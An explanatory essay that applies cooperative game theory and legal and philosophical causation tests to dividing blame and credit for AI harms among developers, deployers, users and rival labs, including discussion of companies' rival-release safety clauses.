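# Dividing responsibility among many actors for AI harms and safety gains

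## The problem of shared causes and the main rules for dividing them

When an AI system causes harm, several parties have usually contributed. A developer built the model, a deployer offered it in a product or service, and a user gave it instructions. Successes have many contributors too. If a company withdraws a dangerous model before anyone misuses it, the company, the researcher who found the danger and the donor who funded the researcher can each claim part of the benefit. Dividing responsibility means putting a number on each party's contribution. Courts need such numbers when several defendants must pay for one injury, and donors want them when several organisations report the same success.

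The rules for calculating responsibility come from two fields. Cooperative game theory, the study of how groups share what they produce together, provides the Shapley value, the Banzhaf index and the core. The study of causation in law, philosophy and computer science provides a simple counterfactual comparison and a newer measure, the degree of responsibility. All of these rules start from judgments about what would have happened if some of the parties had acted differently, but they can produce very different numbers from the same judgments.

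### Where the simple test fails

The simplest measure of a party's part in a harm is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without that party's act. Lawyers call the yes-or-no version the but-for test, which an act meets if the harm would not have occurred without it. The measure works well with a single wrongdoer, but it can count the same loss twice when there are two. If a theft required both a flaw in a model and a careless deployer, then fixing the flaw would have prevented the whole loss, and so would a careful deployer. Each party is therefore assigned the whole loss, and their shares add up to twice the loss.

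The opposite problem is overdetermination, where more causes are present than the outcome needs. In the standard legal example, two campers each fail to put out a fire, the fires merge, and the merged fire destroys a lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Because the lodge would still have burned if only one camper had put out their fire, neither camper counts as a cause under the but-for test.

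*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes several forms of overdetermination. In one case, three people lean on a parked car at the top of a mountain, and the force of any two is enough to send it over the edge, so no one person's force was necessary or sufficient. Asbestos cases can have the same structure on a larger scale. If a cancer requires 100 units of exposure and 21 companies each contributed five, every company can truthfully argue that the victim would have fallen ill anyway.

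Legal scholars address this with Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of acts that was enough for the harm and would not have been enough without it. Any 20 of the asbestos companies form such a set, so all 21 are causes. But the test doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. Ferey and Dehez imagine a railway bridge that will collapse under the next train if it carries six extra units of weight. One person has put six units on it and two others have put three each. All three pass the test, although the first could have brought the bridge down alone.

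### Contribution, blame, liability and credit

Some of the confusion about shared responsibility arises because "responsibility" can mean at least four things. Causal contribution depends only on how a party's acts affected the outcome. Moral blame also depends on what the party knew and what it could have done instead. Legal liability is what a court orders a party to pay, and credit is a party's claim on a good outcome.

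*Responsibility and Blame*, the paper by Chockler and Halpern that introduced the degree of responsibility, uses a firing squad to distinguish contribution from blame. Ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the rest hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets bears full causal responsibility for the death, and the other nine bear none. But all ten acted on the same information, so Chockler and Halpern give each a degree of blame of 1/10, the responsibility each could expect to bear. They add that when a doctor's drug kills a patient, blame may depend on what the doctor should have believed. They do not present this as a full account of moral blame, because it leaves out intentions and the alternatives available to the person.

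Alternatives have costs, and Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from a definition that includes them. A person's blameworthiness relative to some alternative act is

δ × (M − c) / M

where δ is how much likelier the person believed the outcome to be under the act than under the alternative, c is the extra cost of the alternative, and M is a constant that sets how heavily cost counts. The final score uses whichever alternative gives the highest figure. Someone who could have prevented a harm only by dying therefore gets little blame for it.

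The definition fails for groups. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a hundred fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. If each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, each one's δ is close to zero, and almost nobody is to blame for the empty lake. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assign blame to groups first, based on what a group could have achieved by coordinating and how difficult that would have been. They then divide the blame among the members using the Shapley value. Under this scheme, fishermen who could easily have agreed on a limit get more blame than fishermen with no common language, who get almost none.

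The American Law Institute's Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, recommends that courts divide damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Often the victim can collect the whole sum from one wrongdoer, who must then recover the others' shares from them. In those cases, the division mainly affects what the wrongdoers owe one another. Economists who follow Ronald Coase would set causation aside and look for the arrangement that leaves society best off.

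The choice of causation test also affects incentives. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (2021) finds that the but-for test can lead to an inefficient equilibrium, in which no injurer gains by changing only their own behavior, even though a different pattern of care would be better overall. For example, if each camper expects the other's fire to burn the lodge anyway, neither has a reason to put out their own. When injurers act simultaneously, both the NESS test and Shapley shares give optimal incentives.

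The same arithmetic applies to credit. *Shapley values*, Sempere's essay for people who compare charities, uses the example of Newton and Leibniz. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented calculus, so by the simple comparison neither contributed anything. This case has the same formal structure as that of the two campers. But unlike damages, which have to add up to what the victim lost, the credit for calculus does not have to add up to a fixed sum.

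### Coalition games, and a theft with three contributors

A coalition game consists of a set N of parties, called players, and a function v that gives a number v(S) for every subset S of N. In a case about harm, v(S) is the harm that the members of S would have caused without the rest. The empty set causes none, so v(∅) = 0. Any subset counts as a coalition, even if its members have no agreement or plan, so the two campers form one without having met.

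Take an invented case. A developer ships an AI agent with a flaw: it obeys instructions that strangers hide in documents. A thief exploits the flaw to empty a bank account holding 90 (thousand dollars, say). The agent can reach the account if the deployer has left payment access switched on by default, or if the user has typed the password into the conversation. In the event both were careless. The loss of 90 therefore occurs if the developer ships the flaw and at least one of deployer and user is careless:

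- v(S) = 90 if S is {developer, deployer}, {developer, user} or all three parties
- v(S) = 0 for every other coalition

Only v(N) = 90 describes what actually happened. The other values are hypothetical and depend on a baseline, which is what a party is assumed to do when it is treated as absent. Here an absent party is one that takes due care: the developer ships the agent without the flaw, the deployer keeps payment access off, and the user keeps the password private. A different baseline can change the results considerably. Suppose an absent deployer offers no product at all. Then the developer and the user could cause no loss without the deployer, the user's carelessness would never make a difference, and the Shapley value would assign 45 each to the developer and the deployer. For the same theft, the deployer's share is 15 under the due-care baseline.

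### Counterfactual impact and the Shapley value

Counterfactual impact is the but-for test with amounts. For a party i it equals

v(N) − v(N∖{i})

where N∖{i} means everyone except i. Without the flaw there would have been no loss, so the developer's impact is 90 − 0 = 90. Without the deployer's carelessness the thief would have got in through the user's password, which makes the deployer's impact 90 − 90 = 0. The user's is 0 for the mirror-image reason. These three figures happen to add up to the loss. With two necessary parties they would have added up to 180, and with the two campers to nothing.

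Lloyd Shapley's "A Value for n-person Games" (1953) proposed an average instead. Let the parties join one at a time, charge each with the harm that its arrival adds, and repeat this for every possible order. A party's Shapley value is its average charge. With three parties there are six orders:

| Order of joining | Developer adds | Deployer adds | User adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| developer, deployer, user | 0 | 90 | 0 |
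| developer, user, deployer | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| deployer, developer, user | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| deployer, user, developer | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| user, developer, deployer | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| user, deployer, developer | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 15 | 15 |

The developer completes the harm in four orders out of six and the others in one each. Orders in which the same parties precede i can be grouped together, which gives the usual formula:

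Shapley value of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, where n is the number of parties and |S| is the number of members of S. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The deployer makes a difference only when it joins the coalition {developer}, which has weight 1/6, so it gets 1/6 × 90 = 15.

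Ferey and Dehez get the same proportions for three firms that poison a salmon pond. The fish die if the pond receives more than 75 units of chemicals. One firm has poured in 50 units and the other two 30 each. The but-for test would put the entire loss on the 50-unit firm, although that firm could not have killed the fish alone. Ferey and Dehez think this "could hardly be considered fair". Under the Shapley value, the 50-unit firm bears two thirds of the loss and the other two bear a sixth each.

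### Why the axioms leave only one formula

The main argument for the formula is that it is the only rule that meets a short list of requirements, or axioms. Without that argument, averaging over six orders may look arbitrary, since the thief's helpers did not arrive in all six.

- Efficiency: the shares sum to v(N).
- Symmetry: two parties that would add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
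- Null player: a party that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each party's share in it is the sum of its shares in those two.

Shapley's own list had three items, because it combined efficiency and the null-player condition, as Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) note in *Shapley Revisited*.

Most of these axioms have an obvious legal meaning. Efficiency means that the victim receives compensation exactly equal to the damage. The null-player axiom means that someone who contributed nothing to the damage owes nothing, such as a driver who was speeding on a distant highway when the parked car went over the edge. Additivity is less obvious, and Ferey and Dehez explain it with an example of two fish farms. Polluters A and B together ruin one farm, while B and C together ruin the other. Under an additive rule, each polluter owes the same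 total whether one court hears both claims or two courts hear them separately.

The proof that only one rule satisfies all four axioms starts with unanimity games, in which a fixed amount of harm occurs if every member of some group T takes part, and none occurs otherwise. Actors outside T are null players, so their share is zero. The members of T are symmetric, so they have equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to the whole harm. Every coalition game can be written as a sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) finds the amount for each group's game, called the group's dividend, by taking the harm the group causes and subtracting the dividends of its smaller subgroups. By additivity, each actor's share in the original game is the sum of their shares in these unanimity games.

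In the theft the dividends are 90 for {developer, deployer}, 90 for {developer, user} and −90 for all three together. The negative figure corrects a double count, since the two pairs would have stolen 180 between them from an account that held 90. Splitting each dividend equally within its group, the developer gets 45 + 45 − 30 = 60, and the deployer and user get 45 − 30 = 15 each. (Splitting dividends by other proportions, such as degrees of fault, gives the weighted Shapley value.)

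Additivity is the axiom people find hardest to accept, but the Shapley value can be derived without it. In the working paper *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982; journal version 1985), Young replaces both additivity and the null-player axiom with strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, if circumstances change so that a party's added contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, its share must not fall. Young proves that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property.

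The proof relies mainly on one consequence of strong monotonicity, that a party's share can depend only on what it adds to each coalition. In a game where no coalition causes any harm, efficiency and symmetry give everyone zero. A party that never adds anything in another game makes the same contributions as it does in the harmless game, so it must also get zero, which is the null-player axiom. In outline, the rest of the proof again splits the game into unanimity games and removes them one at a time. Removing one whose group excludes the deployer leaves the deployer's contributions unchanged, so its share is also unchanged. Repeating this step reduces the game to simpler ones where the answer is already known. The step does not apply to parties that belong to every group, but they are symmetric with one another, so they split what is left equally.

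Symmetry cannot be dropped from Young's list of conditions, though Lundberg and Lee assumed it could when they adapted the list to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample for that setting. For coalition games, one counterexample is a rule that charges each party for what it adds when the parties join in a fixed order. This rule is efficient and strongly monotonic, but if the order is developer, deployer, user, the deployer pays 90 and the user pays nothing, even though they were equally careless.

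How much the uniqueness theorems prove depends on whether the axioms suit the problem, and Bienvenu and colleagues doubt that they always do. They study which entries in a database are responsible for a yes-or-no answer, coded as 1 or 0. If two such outcomes both occur, they add up to 2, which is not a yes-or-no outcome, so additivity has no sensible meaning there. A substitute axiom exists for such games, but they see no compelling reason to want it. Efficiency also causes trouble, because the shares must always add up to 1, so any newly discovered contributor changes everyone else's. This objection has more force for blame and credit than for damages, where the total is a sum of money that somebody has to pay.

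### Three rivals

The Banzhaf index has the same form as the Shapley value with different weights. The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed it in 1965 to measure voting power. It averages a party's added contribution over all coalitions of the other parties and counts each coalition equally:

Banzhaf index of i = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The developer could join four coalitions: nobody, the deployer, the user, or both. It adds 0, 90, 90 and 90 respectively, so its index is the average, 67.5. The deployer adds 90 only when it joins the developer alone, so its index is 90/4 = 22.5, and the user's is the same. The three indices add up to 112.5, which is more than the 90 stolen.

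The Banzhaf index measures the difference a party would make on average if each of the others were careless with probability one half. Three such averages need not add up to the total, which explains the excess. Efficiency is therefore the axiom that the index does not satisfy. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compare these rules as ways to blame AI agents for a joint failure, and warn that the Banzhaf index can over-blame for this reason. They find the same defect in counterfactual impact, which satisfies symmetry, the null-player property and strong monotonicity but not efficiency. Scaling the Banzhaf figures down to 54, 18 and 18 restores efficiency. But the scaled rule is also symmetric and is not the Shapley value, so by Young's theorem it must violate strong monotonicity.

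The core, which Donald Gillies introduced in the 1950s, is a set of divisions, not necessarily a single one. For damages, it contains every division of the total v(N) in which each group pays at least what it would have caused alone. In *How to share joint liability* (2013), Dehez and Ferey call these divisions acceptable judgments because no group of wrongdoers can object to them. They also describe an equivalent upper limit, under which no party or group pays more than the damage it added to what the rest would have caused.

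For the theft, the developer pays x, the deployer pays y and the user pays z. These payments must sum to 90, and none may be negative. The developer and deployer would have caused a loss of 90 without the user, so x + y ≥ 90, which leaves z = 0. The developer and user would have caused the same loss without the deployer, so x + z ≥ 90 and y = 0. Only the division in which the developer pays all 90 passes the test. The Shapley division fails because the user can object to paying 15 for a loss that the other two would have caused anyway.

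The core is often much larger than this, or empty. If two parties were both necessary for a loss of 90, every split is in the core, including 90 and 0, so symmetry is not guaranteed. For the two campers, the core is empty because each would have to take at least 90 out of a total of 90. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this problem by dropping efficiency and assigning as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have prevented by acting better. Their rule assigns neither camper any blame for the fire.

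The core's other weakness is that it can conflict with monotonicity, the requirement that when one coalition's figure rises and all others stay fixed, no member of that coalition gets a smaller amount. A 1985 theorem shows that with five or more parties, no rule that always picks a division from the core can guarantee this, but the Shapley value does. When harms reinforce each other, so that what a party adds never shrinks as the coalition grows, the Shapley value always lies in the core. Dehez and Ferey's main case, a sequence of injuries in which each wrongdoer adds to the damage, meets this condition. The theft does not, because the deployer adds 90 to the developer alone and nothing once the user has also been careless.

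Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility scores each party separately instead of dividing responsibility into shares. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the party's own act decides whether the harm occurs. A party whose act is not a cause scores 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 6 to 5, each winning voter's degree is 1.

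In the theft, the developer's act was decisive as things stood, so k = 0 and its degree is 1. The deployer's act becomes decisive after one change, if the user keeps the password private, so k = 1 and its degree is 1/2. The user's degree is also 1/2, and the three degrees sum to 2. They measure how close each party was to being decisive, so they would be the same whether the thief had taken nine dollars or nine million. The rule satisfies symmetry and the null-player condition, but it does not satisfy efficiency or additivity.

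A person's degree of blame depends on these figures and on what the person believed, and it is higher for someone who believed they were the last safeguard. Suppose the user thought there was a 20 per cent chance of such a flaw. If the user assumed the deployer was careless too, the user's degree of blame is 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1. If the user trusted the deployer to be careful, it is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

Chockler and Halpern's approach can also use information that a coalition game leaves out. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A function that records only whether the bottle breaks doesn't distinguish between them, so the Shapley value would split responsibility evenly. Chockler and Halpern model the sequence of hits, so Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model includes the possibility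 that Billy throws and misses, despite his perfect aim.

Some evidence suggests that people judge in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of findings from the social sciences, reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which players counted triangles as a group and participants then judged how responsible individual players were for the result. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgments better than either the simple counterfactual or a model based on how far off each player's own count had been. These results support the measure as a description of ordinary judgment, but they don't by themselves give courts a reason to use it.

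### The same shares for two different thefts

In a different version of the theft, the flaw alone is enough to empty the account, and the deployer's and user's combined carelessness would also have been enough without it. The railway bridge case has the same structure. The table gives each rule's figures for developer, deployer and user, in that order.

| Rule | Flaw plus at least one careless party | Flaw alone, or both careless parties together |
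|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | 90, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 60, 15, 15 | 60, 15, 15 |
| Banzhaf index | 67.5, 22.5, 22.5 | 67.5, 22.5, 22.5 |
| Core | 90, 0, 0 | empty |
| Degree of responsibility | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

The rules give different answers in the original theft because they compare different situations. Counterfactual impact compares three careless parties only with two, and the harm would still have occurred if either the deployer or the user alone had been careful. The core caps each party's share at its counterfactual impact, so it also assigns these two nothing. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index also include the situations in which only one of the two was careless and that party's carelessness completed the harm. They weight these situations differently. The Shapley value uses a weight of one sixth for the deployer, because the deployer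 joins the developer alone in one of the six possible orders. The Banzhaf index uses one quarter, because {developer} is one of the four coalitions the deployer could join. The degree of responsibility counts the steps to the nearest situation in which a party is decisive, without averaging.

The second column shows that the Shapley value can fail to distinguish an actor who was necessary for a harm from one who could have caused it alone, which is not obvious from the axioms. The developer was necessary for the loss in the original theft but could not have caused it alone, and the reverse was true in the altered theft. Its Shapley value is 60 in both because the formula gives the same result whether v measures the harm a group would cause by itself or the harm it could have prevented by acting well, and switching between these measures turns one theft into the other. The Banzhaf index has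 the same property. Counterfactual impact does show the difference between the two thefts, which is the main thing to know when deciding who could have stopped the loss.

The degree of responsibility has the opposite failing in the altered theft, where it gives all three parties 1/2. Bienvenu and colleagues discuss a database example of the same form and find the tie counterintuitive, because one contributor is enough alone, while the other two are enough only together.

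### The cost of calculating

Three parties form seven non-empty coalitions. Each additional party roughly doubles that number, so ten parties form 1,023 coalitions and twenty form 1,048,575. The core sets a condition for every coalition, and computing the Shapley value or Banzhaf index requires v for every coalition unless the case has some regularity to exploit. The 21 asbestos companies are symmetric, so each owes 1/21, but in general there is no such shortcut. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that exact Shapley values are intractable to compute even for some very simple database queries, and Chockler and Halpern prove that computing their degree of responsibility is also computationally hard.

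The Shapley value is usually estimated by averaging what each party adds over a random sample of the orders in which the parties could join. In the theft example, a thousand random orders would typically put the developer's share within about 1.3 of the true 60, and a hundred thousand within about 0.13. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, however many parties there are. Sampling doesn't correct mistakes in v itself. With twenty parties, there are about a million possible coalitions and only one actually acted, so somebody has to estimate what each of the other sampled coalitions would have done.

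## Ten groups that each release the same dangerous model

One of Sempere's examples needs no estimates because the value for every coalition is obvious. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2 and put it online. GPT-2 is a language model whose largest version OpenAI held back for most of 2019 for fear of misuse. The first copy does 10 million units of damage, and the other nine add none. The arithmetic is the same for ten research groups and a more dangerous model. The damage done by a coalition S, written v(S), is 10 million for every S with at least one member.

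Each group's counterfactual impact is 0, because the other nine releases would have done the same damage without it. Its Shapley value is 1 million, because it adds the full 10 million in damage in the tenth of joining orders where it comes first, and adds nothing otherwise. Its degree of responsibility is 1/10, because nine other groups would have to hold back for its own release to decide the outcome.

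The Banzhaf index gives a much smaller figure. The other nine groups form 2⁹ = 512 coalitions, and a group adds damage only when it joins the empty coalition, so its index is 10 million/512, or about 19,500. All ten indices add up to about 195,000, less than 2 per cent of the 10 million in damage, whereas in the theft they added up to more than the loss.

These amounts are related. Suppose that each of the other groups releases independently with probability p. A group's expected impact is then

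10 million × (1 − p)⁹

which is the damage multiplied by the chance that nobody else releases. If the others are certain to release, p is 1 and the impact is 0. If each is as likely to release as not, the result is the Banzhaf figure. The Shapley value is the average of this expression over all values of p between 0 and 1, so it suits someone who has no idea how likely the others are to release.

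### One release and nine groups standing ready

Now suppose that only one group releases the model, but the other nine had copies ready and would have released them if the first group had not. Philosophers call this pre-emption, meaning that one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

The releasing group's Shapley share now depends on whether the other nine groups count as players and whether v(S) includes what they would have done. If both are true, any one of the ten could have caused the whole damage, so each owes 1 million, including the nine that published nothing. If the releasing group is the only player, it owes the full 10 million. It also owes 10 million if the nine are players but v counts only the release that took place, because the nine are then null players and owe nothing.

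The other rules are just as sensitive to this choice. The table gives the figures for the releasing group.

| Rule | Counting what the nine would have done | Counting only the actual release |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | 0 | 10 million |
| Shapley value | 1 million | 10 million |
| Banzhaf index | about 19,500 | 10 million |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/10 | 1 |

Sempere counts potential replacements when dividing credit. In one example, Sempere supposes that another organisation would have taken the place of the Iodine Global Network, a charity that works on iodising salt, and gives each half the credit, although the other organisation never did the work.

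One reason to count the nine is that who publishes first can be a matter of luck. If ten groups were racing to publish and one won by an hour, it seems arbitrary to assign the winner ten times the responsibility it would have had in a tie. A voting example from Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, offers similar support. Five voters have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a harmful proposal needs 51. The first three vote for it. The first two have 55 votes together, and neither can reach 51 with only the third voter's help, so the third vote contributed nothing. Braham and van Hees suggest that the third voter may still be blameworthy, since that vote was harmless only because of how the others voted. But the third voter did vote for the proposal, while the nine groups published nothing.

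The arguments against counting the nine groups that stood ready to release the model are stronger when deciding who pays compensation. Ferey and Dehez include only the wrongdoers involved in the case and use a due-care baseline, so the releasing group owes all 10 million. Counting the nine would mean either charging them for a release they did not make or leaving the victims 9 million short. It would also let the releasing group reduce its share by finding more groups willing to release the model. With 99 such groups, it would owe only 100,000.

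When the question is who owes damages, these objections seem decisive against any argument that others did, or would have done, the same thing. They have less force when a donor is deciding what to fund, because the donor needs to know whether somebody else would do the work.

### Parfit's objection to shares

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people should not use shares to decide what to do. His 1984 chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" lists doing so as the first mistake and calls it the share-of-the-total view. In one example, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and raising the lift takes the weight of four people. Five rescuers are available, and one of them could instead save ten people elsewhere. If all five go to the mine, each rescuer's share is 20 lives. Since 20 is more than ten, a rescuer who compares shares will go to the mine, and ten people will die needlessly.

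In a second example, one of only four rescuers could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Leaving looks better if the rescuer counts only a 25-life share of the mine rescue, but then all 100 miners die. The Shapley value gives the same shares, 20 lives in the first example and 25 in the second, so Parfit's objection also applies to it. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post, defends Parfit's conclusion with an example in which two people together save two lives that neither could have saved alone. It argues that each should count two lives rather than one. A defender of shares can reply that a court dividing a fixed sum has a different task from a rescuer choosing where to go.

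Parfit replaced shares with the counterfactual comparison, which handles both rescues correctly but assigns zero harm to each of the ten releases. He discussed a smaller, similar case in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter makes the victim worse off, given what the other does. In 1984 he addressed this by adding the principle that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself. The responsible actors are the smallest set who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. For the ten releases, that set is all ten groups.

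This definition has trouble with pre-emption. If one group releases the model while nine others stand ready to do so, the damage is avoided only if all ten hold back. The smallest group that could have prevented the damage therefore seems to include the nine that never released it.

Frank Jackson disputed the principle itself, because he thought it a truism that if an act is wrong because of its effects, those effects must be its own. Ben Eggleston accepted the principle but argued that it committed Parfit to giving moral weight to mere participation, which contradicted Parfit's case against shares. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, replies that an act belongs to the harmful set because of its own causal role, even when it makes no difference to whether the harm occurs. On this reading, the set includes a group that published a working copy but not one that only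 praised the release.

By then Parfit had withdrawn the principle. *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988) distinguishes what is wrong given all the facts from what is wrong given what a person had reason to believe, and ties blame to the second. If neither gunman knows about the other, each has good reason to think that his shot will kill someone who would otherwise live. Each therefore acts wrongly, and we can say so without mentioning the group. The same holds for ten groups if each believed it was the only one about to release the model.

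### Counting the sets that were enough

The NESS test deals with the ten releases more directly. Each release was enough to cause the damage by itself, so all ten are causes. The nine groups that only stood ready to release the model are not causes, because the test requires every element of the sufficient set to have occurred.

The test is harder to apply to releases that come one after another. If the tenth group publishes a year after the first, after the damage is complete, its release still looks like a sufficient set with one member. A defender of the test can answer that a sufficient set must also include somebody obtaining and misusing that copy, and nobody had obtained the tenth copy when the damage occurred. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) instead combines the test with a condition that a cause must make a counterfactual difference.

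Braham and van Hees use the test to measure how much each act contributed. They list every set of the performed acts that was enough for the outcome, then count the sets that would not have been enough without a given act. The act's degree of causation is its count divided by the sum of the counts for all acts. Each of the ten releases is needed in only one set, the one containing just that release, so each has a degree of 1/10. The method amounts to a Banzhaf index scaled so that the shares add up to 1.

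They also considered counting only minimal sets, in which every member is needed, but rejected this method because of a committee example. A motion passes if the first member votes for it or if any three of the other four members do. All five vote in favor. The first member belongs to only one minimal set and each of the others belongs to three, so the method gives 1/13 to the most powerful member and 3/13 to each of the others. Counting every set in which a member is critical gives 11/23 to the first member and 3/23 to each of the others. The Shapley value would give 3/5 to the first member and 1/10 to each of the others.

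Braham and van Hees found a further problem when firms merge. Three firms dump different toxins into a river, and each toxin alone would kill all the fish, so each firm's degree is 1/3. If the first firm buys the third and dumps both toxins, the two remaining firms get 1/2 each, even though the river receives the same toxins. Counting separate acts instead of firms more sensibly gives the merged firm 2/3 and the other firm 1/3.

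The Shapley value has the same problem with mergers. If two of the ten groups merged and still released both copies, their combined share would fall from 2 million to about 1.1 million, and the other eight would each pay more. Dividing responsibility by release rather than by group would keep the merged group's share at 2 million, but a group would then owe more for posting the same file on several websites.

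Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that causation does not need degrees. In their example, three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of the first person's liquid pollutes the lake, the second person's evaporates completely, and one drop of the third's remains. The first person is more culpable than the third, but this may just be because the first caused more pollution, and we can say this without calling the first "more of a cause". Baron and colleagues also object that rival measures of causal contribution give very different results, with no clear reason to prefer one.

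Their explanation works well when each person's part of the harm is separate, but the ten releases caused a single loss, and no group caused more of it than another. One could still count sufficient sets to divide the cost, without calling the result a degree of causation. Braham and van Hees warn that their figures do not measure blame. If a junior officer orders a wrongful execution and a senior officer who could have overruled the order stays silent, the two have equal causal shares, but the senior officer is more responsible.

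Ferey and Dehez sort overdetermined cases by whether each act was necessary for the harm and whether it would have been enough alone. The ten releases fall in the same category as the two campfires. The typology also covers acts that cancel each other out. In one case, A and B push a car with forces of 5 and 20, while C pushes it the other way with a force of 15. A net force of at least 10 in either direction destroys the car. B or C alone would have destroyed it, but together they leave a net force of only 5, and A's push raises that to 10. The Shapley value assigns each of them a third of the harm.

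Braham and van Hees object to the Shapley value because it is additive. Combining two situations can create new causal relations, and they see no reason why the shares in the combined case should be sums of the original shares. Ferey and Dehez's example of the two fish farms is a convincing defense when the harms are separate, but it does not answer the objection when harms interact. The disagreement does not affect the ten releases, since any efficient and symmetric rule gives each group a tenth.

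### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

People who build a dangerous system sometimes defend the decision by saying someone else would build it anyway. In coalition-game terms, this defense treats the other builders' behavior as part of the background and leaves them off the list of players. The damage then occurs even if no player acts, so the builder adds nothing and its share is zero. With the same facts, the builder's share was 10 million when the calculation ignored the others' plans and 1 million when it included the others as players.

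The defense relies on a prediction that may be wrong. If nine other groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing, there is a 39 per cent chance that none of them will, and the first group's expected impact is 3.9 million. At 20 per cent each, the expected impact is still 1.3 million. The groups may also influence one another. Parfit considers two gunmen who agree in advance that both will shoot. The death is overdetermined by the time they fire, but not when they make the agreement, because neither would have shot without the other. Similarly, a developer that speeds up its work may be one of the reasons its rivals do the same.

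Even a correct prediction doesn't establish that the builder is blameless. Braham and van Hees describe a firm whose toxin couldn't kill the fish alone, and the fish would have died even if the firm had withheld it. They still assign the firm a fifth of the causal contribution, because its toxin and one of the other firm's two toxins were together enough to kill the fish. In their view, being unable to prevent a harm does not by itself excuse someone who helped cause it.

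Parfit reaches a similar conclusion about what people should do. If holding back has no downside, it cannot make the outcome worse, and it makes the outcome better if everyone else holds back too. So anyone who sees any chance that all the others will hold back should do the same. But if holding back alone has a downside, the best choice depends on what the others are likely to do.

The defense is more persuasive when the replacement would do more damage. Suppose a careful developer releases a model that causes 6 million in damage, and this keeps a careless rival from releasing one that would cause 10 million. The careful release then reduces total damage by 4 million. This benefit disappears if the rival releases its model anyway.

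### Safety frameworks that refer to rivals

Some AI companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities, refer to what competitors do. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

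In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version, which may change the 2025 wording.

The condition about overall risk implies judging a developer by its counterfactual impact once the rival has released its system. If the ten groups released their models in sequence and each applied this condition, the first would be responsible for 10 million and the other nine for nothing. A fixed order of joining produces the same charges, which violate symmetry. The clause is narrower than the "someone else will" defense because it applies only after a rival has released a system. The requirement to remain more protective goes beyond counterfactual impact, since it applies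 even if weaker safeguards would add no risk.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which is also in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect in July. Version 3.0 also provides for regular Risk Reports. Zvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these reports should be candid about models that pose a high absolute risk but add little marginal risk because other companies' models are also dangerous.

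Absolute risk corresponds to v({i}), the damage a company's model would do if it were the only one released, and marginal risk corresponds to counterfactual impact. For each of the ten releases, absolute risk is 10 million and marginal risk is 0. From both figures, readers would learn that the model is dangerous and that withdrawing only one company's release would not reduce the damage. Neither figure is a company's share of the damage, and the ten absolute figures would add up to 100 million.

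The best argument for rival-release clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already freely available, a careful company that withholds its own version may lose customers to a less careful one without preventing any harm. Another argument is honesty. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for companies to be open about their constraints than to keep commitments they will not follow. But it warns that other companies may use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

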